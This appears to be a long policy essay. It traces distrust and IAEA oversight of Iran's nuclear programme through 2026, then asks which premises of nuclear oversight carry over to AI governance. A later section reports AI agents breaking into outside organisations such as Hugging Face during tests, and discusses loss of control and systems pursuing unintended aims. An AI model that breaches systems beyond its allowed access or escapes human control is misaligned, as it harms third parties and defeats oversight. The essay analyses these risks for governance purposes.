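Iran's present rulers inherited the Shah's signature on the NPT, along with a working research reactor, two half-built power reactors and many engineers trained in the West. Western governments had helped to provide the reactors and training because they trusted the Shah, but most of them soon distrusted the government that replaced him.

### Western help for the Shah

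The United States agreed in 1957 to help Iran with civil nuclear work. Ten years later Iran started up an American research reactor in Tehran that ran on weapons-grade uranium. In the 1970s the Shah planned about twenty power reactors. A West German company began building two of them at Bushehr, on the Gulf coast, and Iran bought a share in an enrichment plant in France. President Gerald Ford's administration was willing to consider selling Iran a plant for separating plutonium.

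This trust rested mostly on the Shah's alliance with the United States. He bought American weapons and opposed the Soviet Union. Little in the way he governed was reassuring. Power was concentrated in him personally, and Way and Weeks later linked this kind of rule to seeking nuclear weapons. In 1974 he told a French journalist that Iran would have nuclear weapons sooner than people thought, but his government retracted the remark. A Pentagon memo of the same year warned that an aggressive successor to the Shah might want nuclear weapons to dominate the region.

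After revolutionaries overthrew the Shah in 1979, the United States cut off reactor fuel, the Germans left Bushehr unfinished, and France withheld enriched uranium from the plant in which Iran still owned a share. Foreign governments no longer trusted Iran, but it kept the Tehran reactor and many of its engineers. In 2010, Iran's rulers said they were enriching uranium to 20 per cent to fuel that reactor, which Iran had by then converted to use fuel of that level. Ever since the revolution, they have also cited the lost supplies as evidence that a country relying on foreign fuel can lose it suddenly.

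### What Iran hid

In August 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was building an underground enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. Heavy water lets a reactor run on natural uranium, and such reactors can make plutonium well suited to bombs. Russia was finishing one of the Bushehr reactors and would supply its fuel, so Iran had no near-term civil need for an enrichment plant as large as Natanz.

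Building Natanz in secret did not in itself break Iran's safeguards agreement. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) explains in a footnote that, under the original rule, a state normally didn't have to submit a plant's design until 180 days before nuclear material was due to arrive. Iran breached the agreement by failing to declare work it had done with uranium over 18 years. Other governments also worried that Iran, having hidden small experiments, might be hiding larger ones.

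In late 2003 Iran agreed with Britain, France and Germany to suspend enrichment and signed an Additional Protocol, which it applied without ratifying. But in August 2005 it resumed turning uranium ore into the gas that centrifuges need. The next month the IAEA's Board found Iran non-compliant, a step it never took against South Korea. When the Board reported the case to the Security Council in February 2006, Iran stopped applying the protocol. By April it was enriching uranium at Natanz, and in December the Council imposed the first of several rounds of sanctions.

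The suspicion of a weapons programme was well founded, but partly out of date. American intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that Iran had been working on a bomb and had stopped in 2003, mainly because of international pressure. In December 2015 the IAEA likewise described an organised effort up to the end of 2003, some scattered work until 2009 and no credible sign of any after that.

Iran did little in the meantime to earn trust. In September 2009 the leaders of the United States, Britain and France disclosed that it was building another enrichment plant, inside a mountain at Fordow. Iran had told the IAEA about the plant only days earlier, apparently after learning that Western intelligence had found it. Fordow had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, too few to supply a power station with fuel but enough to enrich uranium for a bomb.

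### A deal designed to need little trust

By 2013 Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges, and American and European sanctions had cut its oil exports by roughly half, so both sides had reason to negotiate. In July 2015, under the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear work in return for relief from sanctions. President Barack Obama said the deal was built on verification, not on trust.

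The American negotiators wanted to lengthen Iran's breakout time, which is how long it would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Turning the uranium into a weapon would take longer. They estimated the breakout time before the deal at two to three months and wanted at least a year, so that other governments could notice a breach and respond.

Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units, and breakout time is roughly the work one bomb requires divided by the work a country's centrifuges can do in a year. Producing 25 kg of uranium-235 at 90 per cent enrichment from natural uranium takes about 5,400 units. The small stock of low-enriched uranium that the deal let Iran keep would save about 900 of these, leaving 4,500. Iran could also go on enriching with 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type, each of which does about 0.9 units a year, or some 4,550 in all.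 Dividing 4,500 by 4,550 gives a breakout time of about a year. (The exact figures depend on how much uranium-235 the plant leaves in its waste.)

| Subject | What the deal required | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment level | No higher than 3.67% | 15 years |
| Stock of enriched uranium | No more than about 203 kg | 15 years |
| Centrifuges enriching uranium | No more than 5,060, all at Natanz | 10 years |
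| Centrifuge workshops | Continuous IAEA monitoring | 20 years |
| Uranium mines and mills | Continuous IAEA monitoring | 25 years |

Inspectors monitored the workshops and mines, which made it much harder for Iran to equip a secret plant because it would need centrifuges and uranium they had never counted. Iran also resumed applying the Additional Protocol, and if it refused inspectors entry to a suspicious site, a joint commission could settle the matter within 24 days. It shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia and filled the core of its unfinished Arak reactor with concrete.

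The deal allowed UN sanctions on Iran to return even if its friends Russia and China objected. If a party complained that Iran was breaking the deal, the old sanctions would come back unless the Security Council passed a resolution within 30 days to continue the relief from them. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so Britain or France alone could restore the sanctions.

In terms of Kydd's model, early warning reduced what other governments would lose if Iran cheated, and the threat of sanctions reduced what Iran would gain. Both lowered the amount of trust the deal needed, but neither protected Iran. If the United States stopped keeping its promises, Iran's only real remedy was to resume the nuclear work it had given up.

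### The American withdrawal and enrichment to 60 per cent

President Donald Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018 and brought back American sanctions. The IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits, apart from twice holding slightly too much heavy water. Trump objected mainly that the limits would expire and that the deal left out issues such as Iran's missiles and its support for armed groups. Inspections could not resolve this distrust, because they showed only whether Iran was complying with the deal at the time.

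Iran kept to the limits for another year while the European governments tried, and largely failed, to preserve its trade. It then exceeded the limits in stages. It enriched uranium to 20 per cent again in January 2021, soon after assassins killed its leading nuclear weapons scientist, and to 60 per cent that April, days after an explosion at Natanz that Iran blamed on Israel. It also cut back inspections. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol, and in June 2022 it removed the cameras and other equipment the IAEA had installed under the deal. The agency lost track of how many centrifuges Iran was making and says it will never be able to fill that gap in its knowledge (IAEA, 2025).

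Iran said it needed uranium enriched to 60 per cent to make medical isotopes. Other countries make these isotopes from less enriched uranium, and Hürriyet Daily News' *UN watchdog calls on Iran to urgently allow 'long overdue' uranium stockpile* reported that, according to the IAEA, no other country without nuclear weapons has enriched that far. Iran may have meant the stock mostly as leverage in negotiations, but it still drastically shortened the breakout time. Starting from 60 per cent, one bomb's worth takes about 60 units of work, which the 5,060 old centrifuges in the earlier calculation could do in about five days. By 2024 American officials put the actual breakout time at a week or two.

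In November 2024 Iran agreed to stop adding to this stock, and inspectors saw it preparing to do so at Fordow, according to Kıbrıs Manşet's *UAEA, İran'ın Yüzde 60 Zenginleştirilmiş Uranyum Stokunu Artırmama Talebini Kabul Ettiğini Bildirdi*. The IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, said the offer was unconditional. Days later the agency's Board passed a Western resolution criticising Iran, and Iran responded by enriching faster. The stock grew from about 180 kg that autumn to about 410 kg the following May.

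The IAEA estimated that Iran's stockpile of uranium enriched to 60 per cent had reached 440.9 kg by 13 June 2025. It contained about 265 kg of uranium-235 (440.9 × 0.6), or 10.6 significant quantities of 25 kg each. Some uranium-235 would end up in the waste during further enrichment, so the stockpile was enough for roughly ten bombs.

### From the Board's finding to war

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. The finding concerned Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate fully over nuclear material and activities at several undeclared places, not its 60 per cent uranium, which it had declared. Inspectors had found traces of uranium at the undeclared places. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) explained that Western officials suspect the traces come from the weapons programme Iran is thought to have run until 2003.

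Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and on 22 June the United States attacked three of them, at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. Israel's government said Iran was close to a bomb, but American intelligence agencies had told Congress in March that they did not think Iran was building one. Both claims might have fitted the same facts, since Iran could have been weeks from having the uranium for a bomb without having decided to make one.

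The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and in July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. In September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed in Cairo on how inspections could resume at bombed and undamaged sites. By then Britain, France and Germany had triggered the return of UN sanctions, citing Iran's breaches of the 2015 deal. Russia said this had no legal basis and called the three governments "chronic violators", according to the UN's account of the meeting at which the Security Council failed to extend sanctions relief. The sanctions took effect again on 28 September, as the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* reported. In November the Board demanded information about the uranium stock, and Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement the same day.

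American and Iranian negotiators met indirectly in Geneva on 17 and 26 February 2026, with Grossi advising on inspections. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. The strikes hit more nuclear sites and, according to La Nouvelle Tribune (2026), killed Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. Khamenei had long said that Islam forbade nuclear weapons. Outsiders disagreed about how much this ruling restrained Iran, but anyone who had relied on it now had to judge his successors instead.

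A settlement looked possible on 17 June, when Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum. It left the fate of the enriched uranium to a final agreement and listed dilution inside Iran under IAEA supervision as one method. The draft would waive sanctions without permanently ending them, according to AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026). Trump declared the memorandum over on 8 July, and later that month Iran said the United States had suspended all its commitments.

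On 9 September 2026 the Board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. The vote was 23 to 3, with Russia, China and Niger against and 8 abstentions (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). The American and European sponsors argued, in a statement published by the FCDO, that the Board had a legal duty to report its finding and had delayed doing so for more than a year to give Iran time. Iran called the resolution political. The referral has had little practical effect so far, because Russia and China can veto new penalties and the UN's old sanctions had already returned.

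### What the inspectors know

Inspectors have visited only one Iranian nuclear site since the war resumed in February 2026. They went to the Bushehr power station, which runs on Russian fuel, in June, September and October. Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), which prints Grossi's November report in Persian, shows that Iran had still given the agency no information about its other declared sites or the material in them.

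| Subject | What the IAEA has found | What it cannot verify |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium at up to 60% | Iran had 440.9 kg on 13 June 2025, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kg | How much is left, where it is and in what form |
| Enrichment | Iran has declared four enrichment plants, and attacks hit at least three of them | Whether Iran is enriching anywhere |
| New plant at Isfahan | Iran declared it in June 2025 | Its exact location, and whether it holds nuclear material |
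| Centrifuges | Iran ended access to its workshops in February 2021 | How many centrifuges Iran now has |
| Undeclared places | Traces of uranium that Iran has not credibly explained | Whether Iran still has undeclared material |
| Diversion | No finding that Iran has moved declared material into a weapon | That it has not done so |

The last row is easy to misread. Arab News quoted the November report as saying that the agency cannot conclude "that there has been no diversion". The agency lacks the evidence to rule out diversion, and this would be just as true if all the uranium were lying untouched under rubble. Iran's refusal to account for the material gives outsiders some reason for suspicion, but the refusal also has other explanations.

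Satellite images help only a little. In early 2026 they showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to tunnels in Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched to up to 20 and 60 per cent. In October Grossi told the Security Council that the agency had seen no attempt to repair or rebuild the damaged plants since June 2025. According to Murphy, the IAEA believes that more than 200 kg of the most enriched uranium is still at one site, which would be nearly five significant quantities. But satellites cannot measure enrichment, and lorries could have moved the containers.

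The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) aims to detect the loss of a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within one month, and it reminded Iran of this goal in July 2025 (IAEA, 2026). By mid-November 2026, the agency had gone 17 months without checking about ten times that amount in Iran.

### Iran's case

Iran's government says that its programme is peaceful and that the NPT gives it a right to enrich uranium, as other countries without nuclear weapons do. The treaty does not settle whether it does. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) records that the Security Council resolution endorsing the 2015 deal recalled the right to peaceful nuclear energy "without discrimination". The opposing argument is that this right comes with duties, above all to declare nuclear material, and that the UN resolutions now back in force require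 Iran to stop enriching. Iran, Russia and China deny that those resolutions are in force. In November 2026 Iran also ruled out sending its enriched uranium abroad, according to International Business Times' *Iran says its enriched uranium will stay in the country* (2026).

Iranian officials also argue that the governments overseeing them cannot be trusted. In February 2026 Araghchi said the American withdrawal in 2018 had "dealt a profound blow to trust", according to *Debunking Iran's Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026), a Jewish Press editorial strongly critical of Iran. He has a good case on this point, since the United States left a deal that the inspectors said Iran was complying with. American and Israeli forces then attacked Iran twice while it was negotiating with Washington.

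Inspectors had been visiting Natanz and Fordow regularly until Israel's bombing began, which casts doubt on the editorial's claim that openness is the surest protection against attack. Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, has suggested that the request to return is probably meant to measure how well American weapons worked. Iran has also accused Grossi of passing sensitive information to the United States and Israel, according to Savage Minds' *Iran’s Nuclear Standoff*. Outsiders have not confirmed this, but an attacker could benefit without a leak, because the agency's reports go to all 35 governments on its Board, including the American one.

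Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's nuclear agency, said in late November that inspectors could not ask to see bombed sites until the IAEA condemned the attacks. He added that Iran had built underground to protect its vulnerable plants, not to hide them, as reported in Republic World's *Iran Sets Condition For IAEA Nuclear Inspections* (2026). This is a fair explanation, particularly as Iraq repeatedly bombed Bushehr in the 1980s, but it does not explain why Iran told the IAEA about Natanz and Fordow only when others had found them or were about to. Grossi told the Board on the first day of the 2025 strikes that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities, but Iran wants a plainer condemnation.

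Libya's experience may also have made Iran's leaders wary of giving up their nuclear programme. In December 2003 Muammar Gaddafi gave up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes after secret talks with the United States and Britain. American aircraft flew out centrifuge parts and the bomb drawings from the Khan network, and Washington lifted most of its sanctions the following year. In 2011 Libyans rose against Gaddafi, NATO aircraft bombed his forces under a Security Council mandate to protect civilians, and rebels killed him. In a speech that March, before Gaddafi's death, Khamenei said that Gaddafi had packed up his nuclear equipment and handed it to the West, and told Iranians to look at the result.

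The comparison with Libya has weaknesses. Many of Libya's centrifuges were still in their crates, and Gaddafi might well have had no bomb by 2011 even if he had continued the programme. NATO intervened because of how he treated the uprising, and he might have been attacked sooner if he had not disarmed. But a bomb might also have kept NATO away, and that possibility is enough to worry an Iranian leader.

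Iran's experience may now count for more than Libya's or North Korea's. Libya gave up enrichment and North Korea built a bomb. Iran did neither, and it has been at war over its programme twice in two years. Some Iranians will conclude that stopping short of a bomb was the mistake, while others may think that enriching to 60 per cent brought on the attacks.

### Whether pressure and force reduced the danger

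Premise 5 is that closer oversight of distrusted governments prevents more risk than it creates by provoking them. This is hard to test in Iran's case, because other governments combined inspection with sanctions, sabotage and bombing, and nobody knows what Iran would have done if they had left it alone.

Pressure seems to have worked at least once. If the American intelligence agencies were right in 2007, Iran stopped its weapons work in 2003 because other governments had exposed its secret sites and were threatening it. But the United States had just invaded neighbouring Iraq, so it is hard to say how much inspectors and diplomats contributed. The sanctions that began in 2006 had a more mixed effect. Iran built thousands more centrifuges under them, but they also helped bring it to the 2015 deal, which reduced its uranium stockpile and let inspectors see more of its nuclear work. Iran also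 gained from the deal, which accepted its right to keep enriching uranium and promised to revive its trade.

After the United States withdrew from the nuclear deal in 2018, it put more pressure on Iran, and both the danger and the uncertainty grew. Defenders of the withdrawal argue that the deal's main limits would have expired by 2031, leaving Iran free to enrich uranium on a large scale. That was a flaw in the deal, but the withdrawal brought the problem forward. Within three years Iran was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, a decade before the deal's limit on enrichment was due to end.

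Bombing destroyed or badly damaged the enrichment plants, which inspectors could never do. It may also have deterred Iran from rebuilding them for as long as American and Israeli aircraft can return. But Iran may no longer need a large plant. By the earlier calculation, 200 of its oldest centrifuges could turn 60 per cent uranium into one bomb's worth of weapons-grade material in about four months. A plant that small would be easy to hide, and since 2021 nobody outside Iran has known how many centrifuges it has. Iraq hid its programme in a similar way after Israel bombed Osirak.

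Force can change a government's intentions as well as its capabilities. Suppose, for illustration, that before the strikes Iran had a 10 per cent chance of trying to build a bomb and a 50 per cent chance of succeeding if it tried, which makes the overall chance of a bomb 5 per cent. If the strikes cut its chance of success to 20 per cent but raised the chance of its trying to 40 per cent, the overall chance rose to 8 per cent. If they raised the chance of its trying to only 20 per cent, the overall chance fell to 4 per cent. Inspectors could estimate Iran's chance of success more precisely by finding the uranium, but its intentions would still be hard to judge.

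It is much clearer that inspectors have lost knowledge of Iran's uranium than that the danger has changed. Before June 2025 they had measured nearly all of the uranium enriched to 60 per cent, even while relations were poor, and now they cannot say where it is. They left because of the attacks, and Iran has refused to let them back. Grossi has proposed gradual steps, perhaps starting from a revised Cairo agreement. Iran says nothing can return to normal while Trump threatens more attacks. On 4 December 2026 Trump said it would "make sense" for Israel to strike again once it had a new government, according to CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*.

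## Which steps of the reasoning hold for AI

The dispute with Iran is partly about 440.9 kg of uranium, which inspectors could find and weigh if Iran let them in. What makes an AI model dangerous is not a material that inspectors can weigh, and many specialists conclude that nuclear oversight is the wrong template for AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ.

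Some of these writers borrow ideas such as deterrence to describe the rivalry between AI powers, while others look for past mistakes to avoid. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put all dangerous nuclear work under an international authority. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve America's lead, so rivals will probably distrust any AI plan that freezes one country's advantage. Hatz adds that the bold proposals of the 1940s make it easier to discuss equally bold ones for AI.

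Her method favoured this result because she left out works that discussed the analogy without engaging closely with a nuclear case, and works that made no recommendations for AI. Writers who had considered the comparison and dropped it were therefore less likely to be counted. But she is right that a nuclear rule can be informative even if it fails for AI, provided we know which difference makes it fail, which is a reason to test the five premises one at a time.

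### Telling peaceful work from harmful work

Premise 1 is that peaceful and harmful work look alike from outside. This is true of uranium enrichment, although an inspector who finds uranium enriched to 60 per cent knows roughly how far it is from use in a bomb. AI has no such scale, and finding a software flaw takes the same skill whether the goal is to fix it or exploit it.

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compare technologies on two scales. Distinguishability is how easily outsiders can tell military uses from civilian ones. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, inspectors checking an arms control agreement have to look more closely. If the technology is also widely used, a close look exposes secrets unrelated to the agreement. In 2023 they rated two dozen technologies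 that states have used to arm themselves, and compared the ratings with the history of arms control.

| | Few uses | Uses almost everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: treaties with few obstacles | Warships and aircraft: treaties with little or restricted inspection |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: treaties with intrusive inspection | Drones, cyber weapons, modern biotechnology, satellites since about 1970: almost no treaties |

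It is hard to tell what a nuclear plant is being used for, but plants are separate from the rest of a country's military activity, which helps explain why governments let inspectors in. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors to spy on their nuclear industry. They did not mention any danger to their armed forces, because a visitor to a reactor learns very little about a country's tanks.

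Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner of the table the "dead zone". The United States and the Soviet Union tried and failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, so Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned systems. The Americans insisted the Shuttle would never be used as a weapon, but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to verify this.

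In their chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone too. Software that plans deliveries for a supermarket can also plan them for an army. To tell which use it has, inspectors might need to see the code, the training data and how the owner uses the system, and few governments would show these to a rival. Vaynman and Volpe therefore think an "IAEA for AI" could not work for the large general-purpose models that other products build on.

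This is a prediction from their theory, since they did not rate AI. They left out any technology that, like electricity, only improves other weapons. The dead zone also contains just five technologies, which is not much evidence that no agreement on AI can be verified.

Governments can also move a technology out of the dead zone, or keep it out, by separating its uses. In 1964, talks on freezing long-range missiles failed partly because Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the missiles were in hardened silos, which satellites could recognise. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments could likewise run military AI on distinct hardware, or mark it in a way outsiders could check.

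Developers have mostly been moving in the other direction. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* lists partnerships of OpenAI with the arms maker Anduril, Microsoft with Palantir, and Meta with Lockheed Martin. It contrasts the developers' products with two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25. The missiles had the same first stage, but a 1987 treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads, whereas no instrument can detect what a model is for.

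The buildings where AI models are trained are easier to find because, as the AI researcher Mark Daley points out in *Proving the Negative* (2026), a large training cluster is an industrial site that needs thousands of chips and a great deal of power and cooling. But the same cluster may serve paying customers, scientists, intelligence agencies and the armed forces. An outsider can therefore tell that somebody is probably training a large model, but not for what purpose.

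Premise 1 is at least as true of AI as of nuclear research. It was an argument for sending inspectors to nuclear sites, and it is also an argument for sending them to data centres, but governments have better reasons to keep inspectors out of data centres.

### How grave and final a mistake would be

Premise 2 is that a wrong guess would be grave and hard to reverse. In the nuclear case, this is because a single bomb matters so much. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), describe the bomb's strategic value as binary because even the oldest, crudest one changes how other countries must treat its owner. They argue that AI's value is continuous, like that of engines or electricity, so a country gains a little from a slightly better model and more from a much better one.

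A government that misjudges a neighbour's enrichment plant may face a nuclear power for decades, but if it misjudges a data centre it may fall a year behind and be able to catch up. This contrast generally holds, although countries also gain nuclear capability in stages. North Korea's first test, in 2006, was weak, and the country needed years more to build missiles that could threaten distant enemies.

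Horowitz and Kahn concede that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could give its creator a lasting advantage, though they call the idea ambiguous and unproven. Their opponents take it much more seriously and expect AI systems to take over the research that produces better AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the view, which it calls the dominance doctrine, that once this process begins, the leader's advantage can only grow, so even a small head start becomes insurmountable.

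Whether a head start grows in this way depends on the shape of the curve. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, examines a common model in which AI capability, A, grows at a rate that depends on its current level:

rate of growth = k × Aʳ

If r is 1, growth is exponential, and a rival that follows the same path three months behind always has the same fraction of the leader's capability. If capability doubles every three months, that fraction is half. If r is above 1, capability rises towards infinity at a definite date. With r at 2, a rival three months behind would have four-fifths of the leader's capability a year before that date, half three months before, and a quarter one month before.

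Nobody expects real capability to become infinite, and Ord argues that even approaching infinity is harder than this model implies, because the time an AI system needs to produce its successor would have to shrink towards zero. If every generation takes three months, only four fit in a year, however large each improvement is. If the first takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit in a year (6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12 months). But developers have to train and test each model, and Ord expects the most explosive phase to end when they can't do this any faster.

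His argument weakens the most extreme forecasts more than it weakens the worry that leads will widen. He shows that growth can be faster than exponential without becoming infinite in a finite time, but the follower's capability would still shrink as a share of the leader's. He also thinks self-improvement would make a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

The evidence does not settle whether any of this will happen. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that AI researchers are divided over whether such an "intelligence explosion" is possible. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) names several companies that work on self-improving AI, including Recursive. Investors probably think the technology might work, since these companies exist, but their belief is not much evidence that it will.

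A large lead in AI might still not bring military dominance. The political scientist James Fearon, writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that an advanced system could find an enemy's nuclear submarines or build a perfect missile defence, as some analysts fear. He argues that an attacker could not rehearse its strike under real conditions, and that the defender could use decoys or find other ways to deliver its bombs. Vaynman and Volpe expect the major powers to reach each milestone too close together for anyone to exploit a lead.

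Even so, a mistaken fear can do damage. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that governments afraid of a first strike may be quick to attack in a crisis, whether or not such a strike is possible. The United States and its allies acted on a mistaken fear when they invaded Iraq in 2003.

In Kydd's model, this dispute affects how much trust a government needs before it holds back. In the earlier illustration, it needed to be 67 per cent sure of the other side. If being exploited meant permanent subjection, S might fall from 0 to −10, and the threshold would rise to 12 / (1 + 12), or about 92 per cent. If being exploited meant only a year of lost sales, S might be 1.5 and the threshold 33 per cent. Two ministers with the same opinion of China, or of the United States, could therefore favour opposite policies because they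 disagree about self-improving software. If a government believed that winning would bring it lasting dominance, it might prefer winning to mutual restraint (T above R), and more trust would not persuade it to hold back.

Some mistakes with AI would be irreversible even if no country gained a decisive lead. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot recall them, and if the model turns out to help people make a virus, every copy will continue to do so. Premise 2 therefore holds for dangerous models that anyone can copy, and for loss of control. It remains unproven for the fear of falling behind, which drives much of the distrust between governments.

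### Harm without bad intent

A country gets a nuclear weapon because its leaders decide to build one, and the work takes years. For nuclear weapons, premise 3, that governments differ in how likely they are to cause the harm, is therefore mostly about what leaders want. AI differs most from nuclear weapons on this point, because an AI developer could cause a disaster that nobody in the company or its government wanted.

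Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in a race between the United States and China. One country might overtake the other, the two might go to war, or people might lose control of systems more intelligent than themselves. Losing control would be a disaster whichever government was ahead. In September 2026 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warned of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). Christiano had long expected progress to be fairly gradual and the technology to be made safe. His warning is one expert's forecast, and others think the danger remote.

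Smaller accidents have already happened. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) mentions several cases in which OpenAI and Anthropic models reached real systems during testing. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face during a test, according to an August report by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency.

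These break-ins are good evidence that two of the world's leading developers could not reliably contain their own systems. They are very weak evidence that either company, let alone the US government, wished the victims harm, so they do not confirm suspicions about American intentions. Even an observer who trusted those intentions would be wrong to find the break-ins reassuring.

In practice, the two kinds of distrust would be hard to separate. Suppose AI agents from an American laboratory broke into a Chinese power company's network during a test. The company's engineers would see an intrusion from American computers, and at first they could not tell whether it was an accident or an attack. If relations were already bad, the Chinese government might well assume it was an attack.

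The remedies also differ. Outside testers and stricter isolation of the test computers would reduce accidents but would do little about a government that intended to use its models for attacks. A government that meant well but had little power over its AI companies would need domestic laws to restrain them. AI also raises the worry, missing from the earlier list of four kinds of distrust, that the system itself might pursue an aim nobody gave it. This could happen even in a country whose government was honest, careful by current standards and firmly in charge of its AI companies.

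If accidents are the main danger, inspectors should start with the most capable AI systems, most of which are in the United States and China, and look at how carefully each developer works. A list of suspect governments is a poor guide to where they should go. Nuclear safety is a better precedent for this than nuclear safeguards. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, governments agreed to notify one another quickly of any accident whose radiation might cross a border. The duty is the same for every country that joined the agreement, whatever others think of its intentions.

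Distrust can also make accidents more likely. Miles Brundage, a specialist in AI policy, argues in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that rivalry pushes companies and countries to cut corners on safety, an effect he says is already visible among commercial developers. In one theoretical model that Hatz reviews, even safety research can backfire in a race because it encourages competitors to release immature systems sooner. A government that speeds up its own AI work because it distrusts a rival may lower the risk of being overtaken but raise the risk of an accident at home.

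Premise 3 still holds for deliberate misuse. Governments presumably differ in how ready they are to use AI for sabotage or to help others build weapons, as they differ over nuclear weapons. But the premise covers only part of the danger from AI, and if Christiano is right, it leaves out the largest part.

### Judging from outside

Premise 4 is that outsiders can tell which governments are more likely to cause harm. Governments have a mixed record of judging one another's nuclear programmes, but they can draw on decades of declarations, inspections, and bombs built or given up. AI has no comparable history, so the premise is mostly untested there.

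Applying the nuclear findings to AI would be risky. Way and Weeks argue that personalist dictators want the bomb because it protects them without strengthening their generals. That explanation may not hold for AI, which is useful to almost every government and company for ordinary reasons. A dictator might want AI mainly to watch his own people, which is a serious danger to them but not the kind that foreign overseers usually have in mind.

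Private developers add another difficulty. A government whose companies train AI models may know little more than their customers do about what the models can do, whereas a government that builds a centrifuge plant knows what it has built. Even the developers are often unsure. Rendall and colleagues describe current methods of assessing AI capabilities as imprecise, unscientific and often wrong. An honest government could therefore unknowingly give foreign inspectors a false account of its country's AI.

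AI is easier for outsiders to examine than Iran's centrifuges in one respect, because anyone with an internet connection can try out the leading commercial models. Vaynman and Volpe expect major advances to be fairly visible because companies want customers and publicity, but they add that a busy commercial trade could also hide military work. Developers also use some models internally before releasing them, if they release them at all.

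The number of suspects also matters. In the earlier example, an intelligence service judged 155 countries, and most of those it suspected were innocent. Only a handful of countries have companies that can train the most capable models, so if those countries agreed, inspectors could check all of them without having to decide which to suspect.

The problem becomes much larger once a model's weights are public. The Khan network had to ship its centrifuge parts, so the authorities could intercept them, but anyone with a hard drive can download a published model. Fearon thinks the main threat from advanced AI is that it could help individuals and small groups make biological or chemical weapons. An overseer could miss these people even if it judged every government correctly.

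So premise 4 matters less for the most capable models, because overseers could watch every country that trains them. It is also of little use for models that anyone can copy, because the most likely culprits may not be governments.

### Whether any AI input can be withheld

Premise 5 is that closer oversight reduces more risk than it provokes. In the nuclear field, overseers can refuse to sell as well as watch. A government that cannot make enriched uranium or plutonium has to get it from one that can, and the seller can insist on inspections in return. Horowitz and Kahn describe the system as essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that others cannot get without them. They argue that AI has no such input.

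Compute is the best candidate for oversight. Girish Sastry and colleagues made the case for it in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Data and algorithms are easy to copy, but chips are physical objects that a regulator can count, and very few companies can make the best ones. Mauricio Baker, who had studied nuclear arms control, argued in 2023 that inspectors could make an AI treaty no harder to check than what nuclear inspectors had already handled, if they focused on hardware and prepared the methods early. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) goes further and treats the NPT and the IAEA as among the strongest precedents for binding rules on AI.

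Horowitz and Kahn accept that the supply of chips is concentrated but expect this to be temporary. Chinese companies have a strong incentive to learn to make advanced chips themselves, and smugglers have reportedly already brought large numbers of Nvidia's chips into China. Horowitz and Kahn also point out that if freely available models are good enough for most businesses and armies, few governments will need a large stock of restricted chips.

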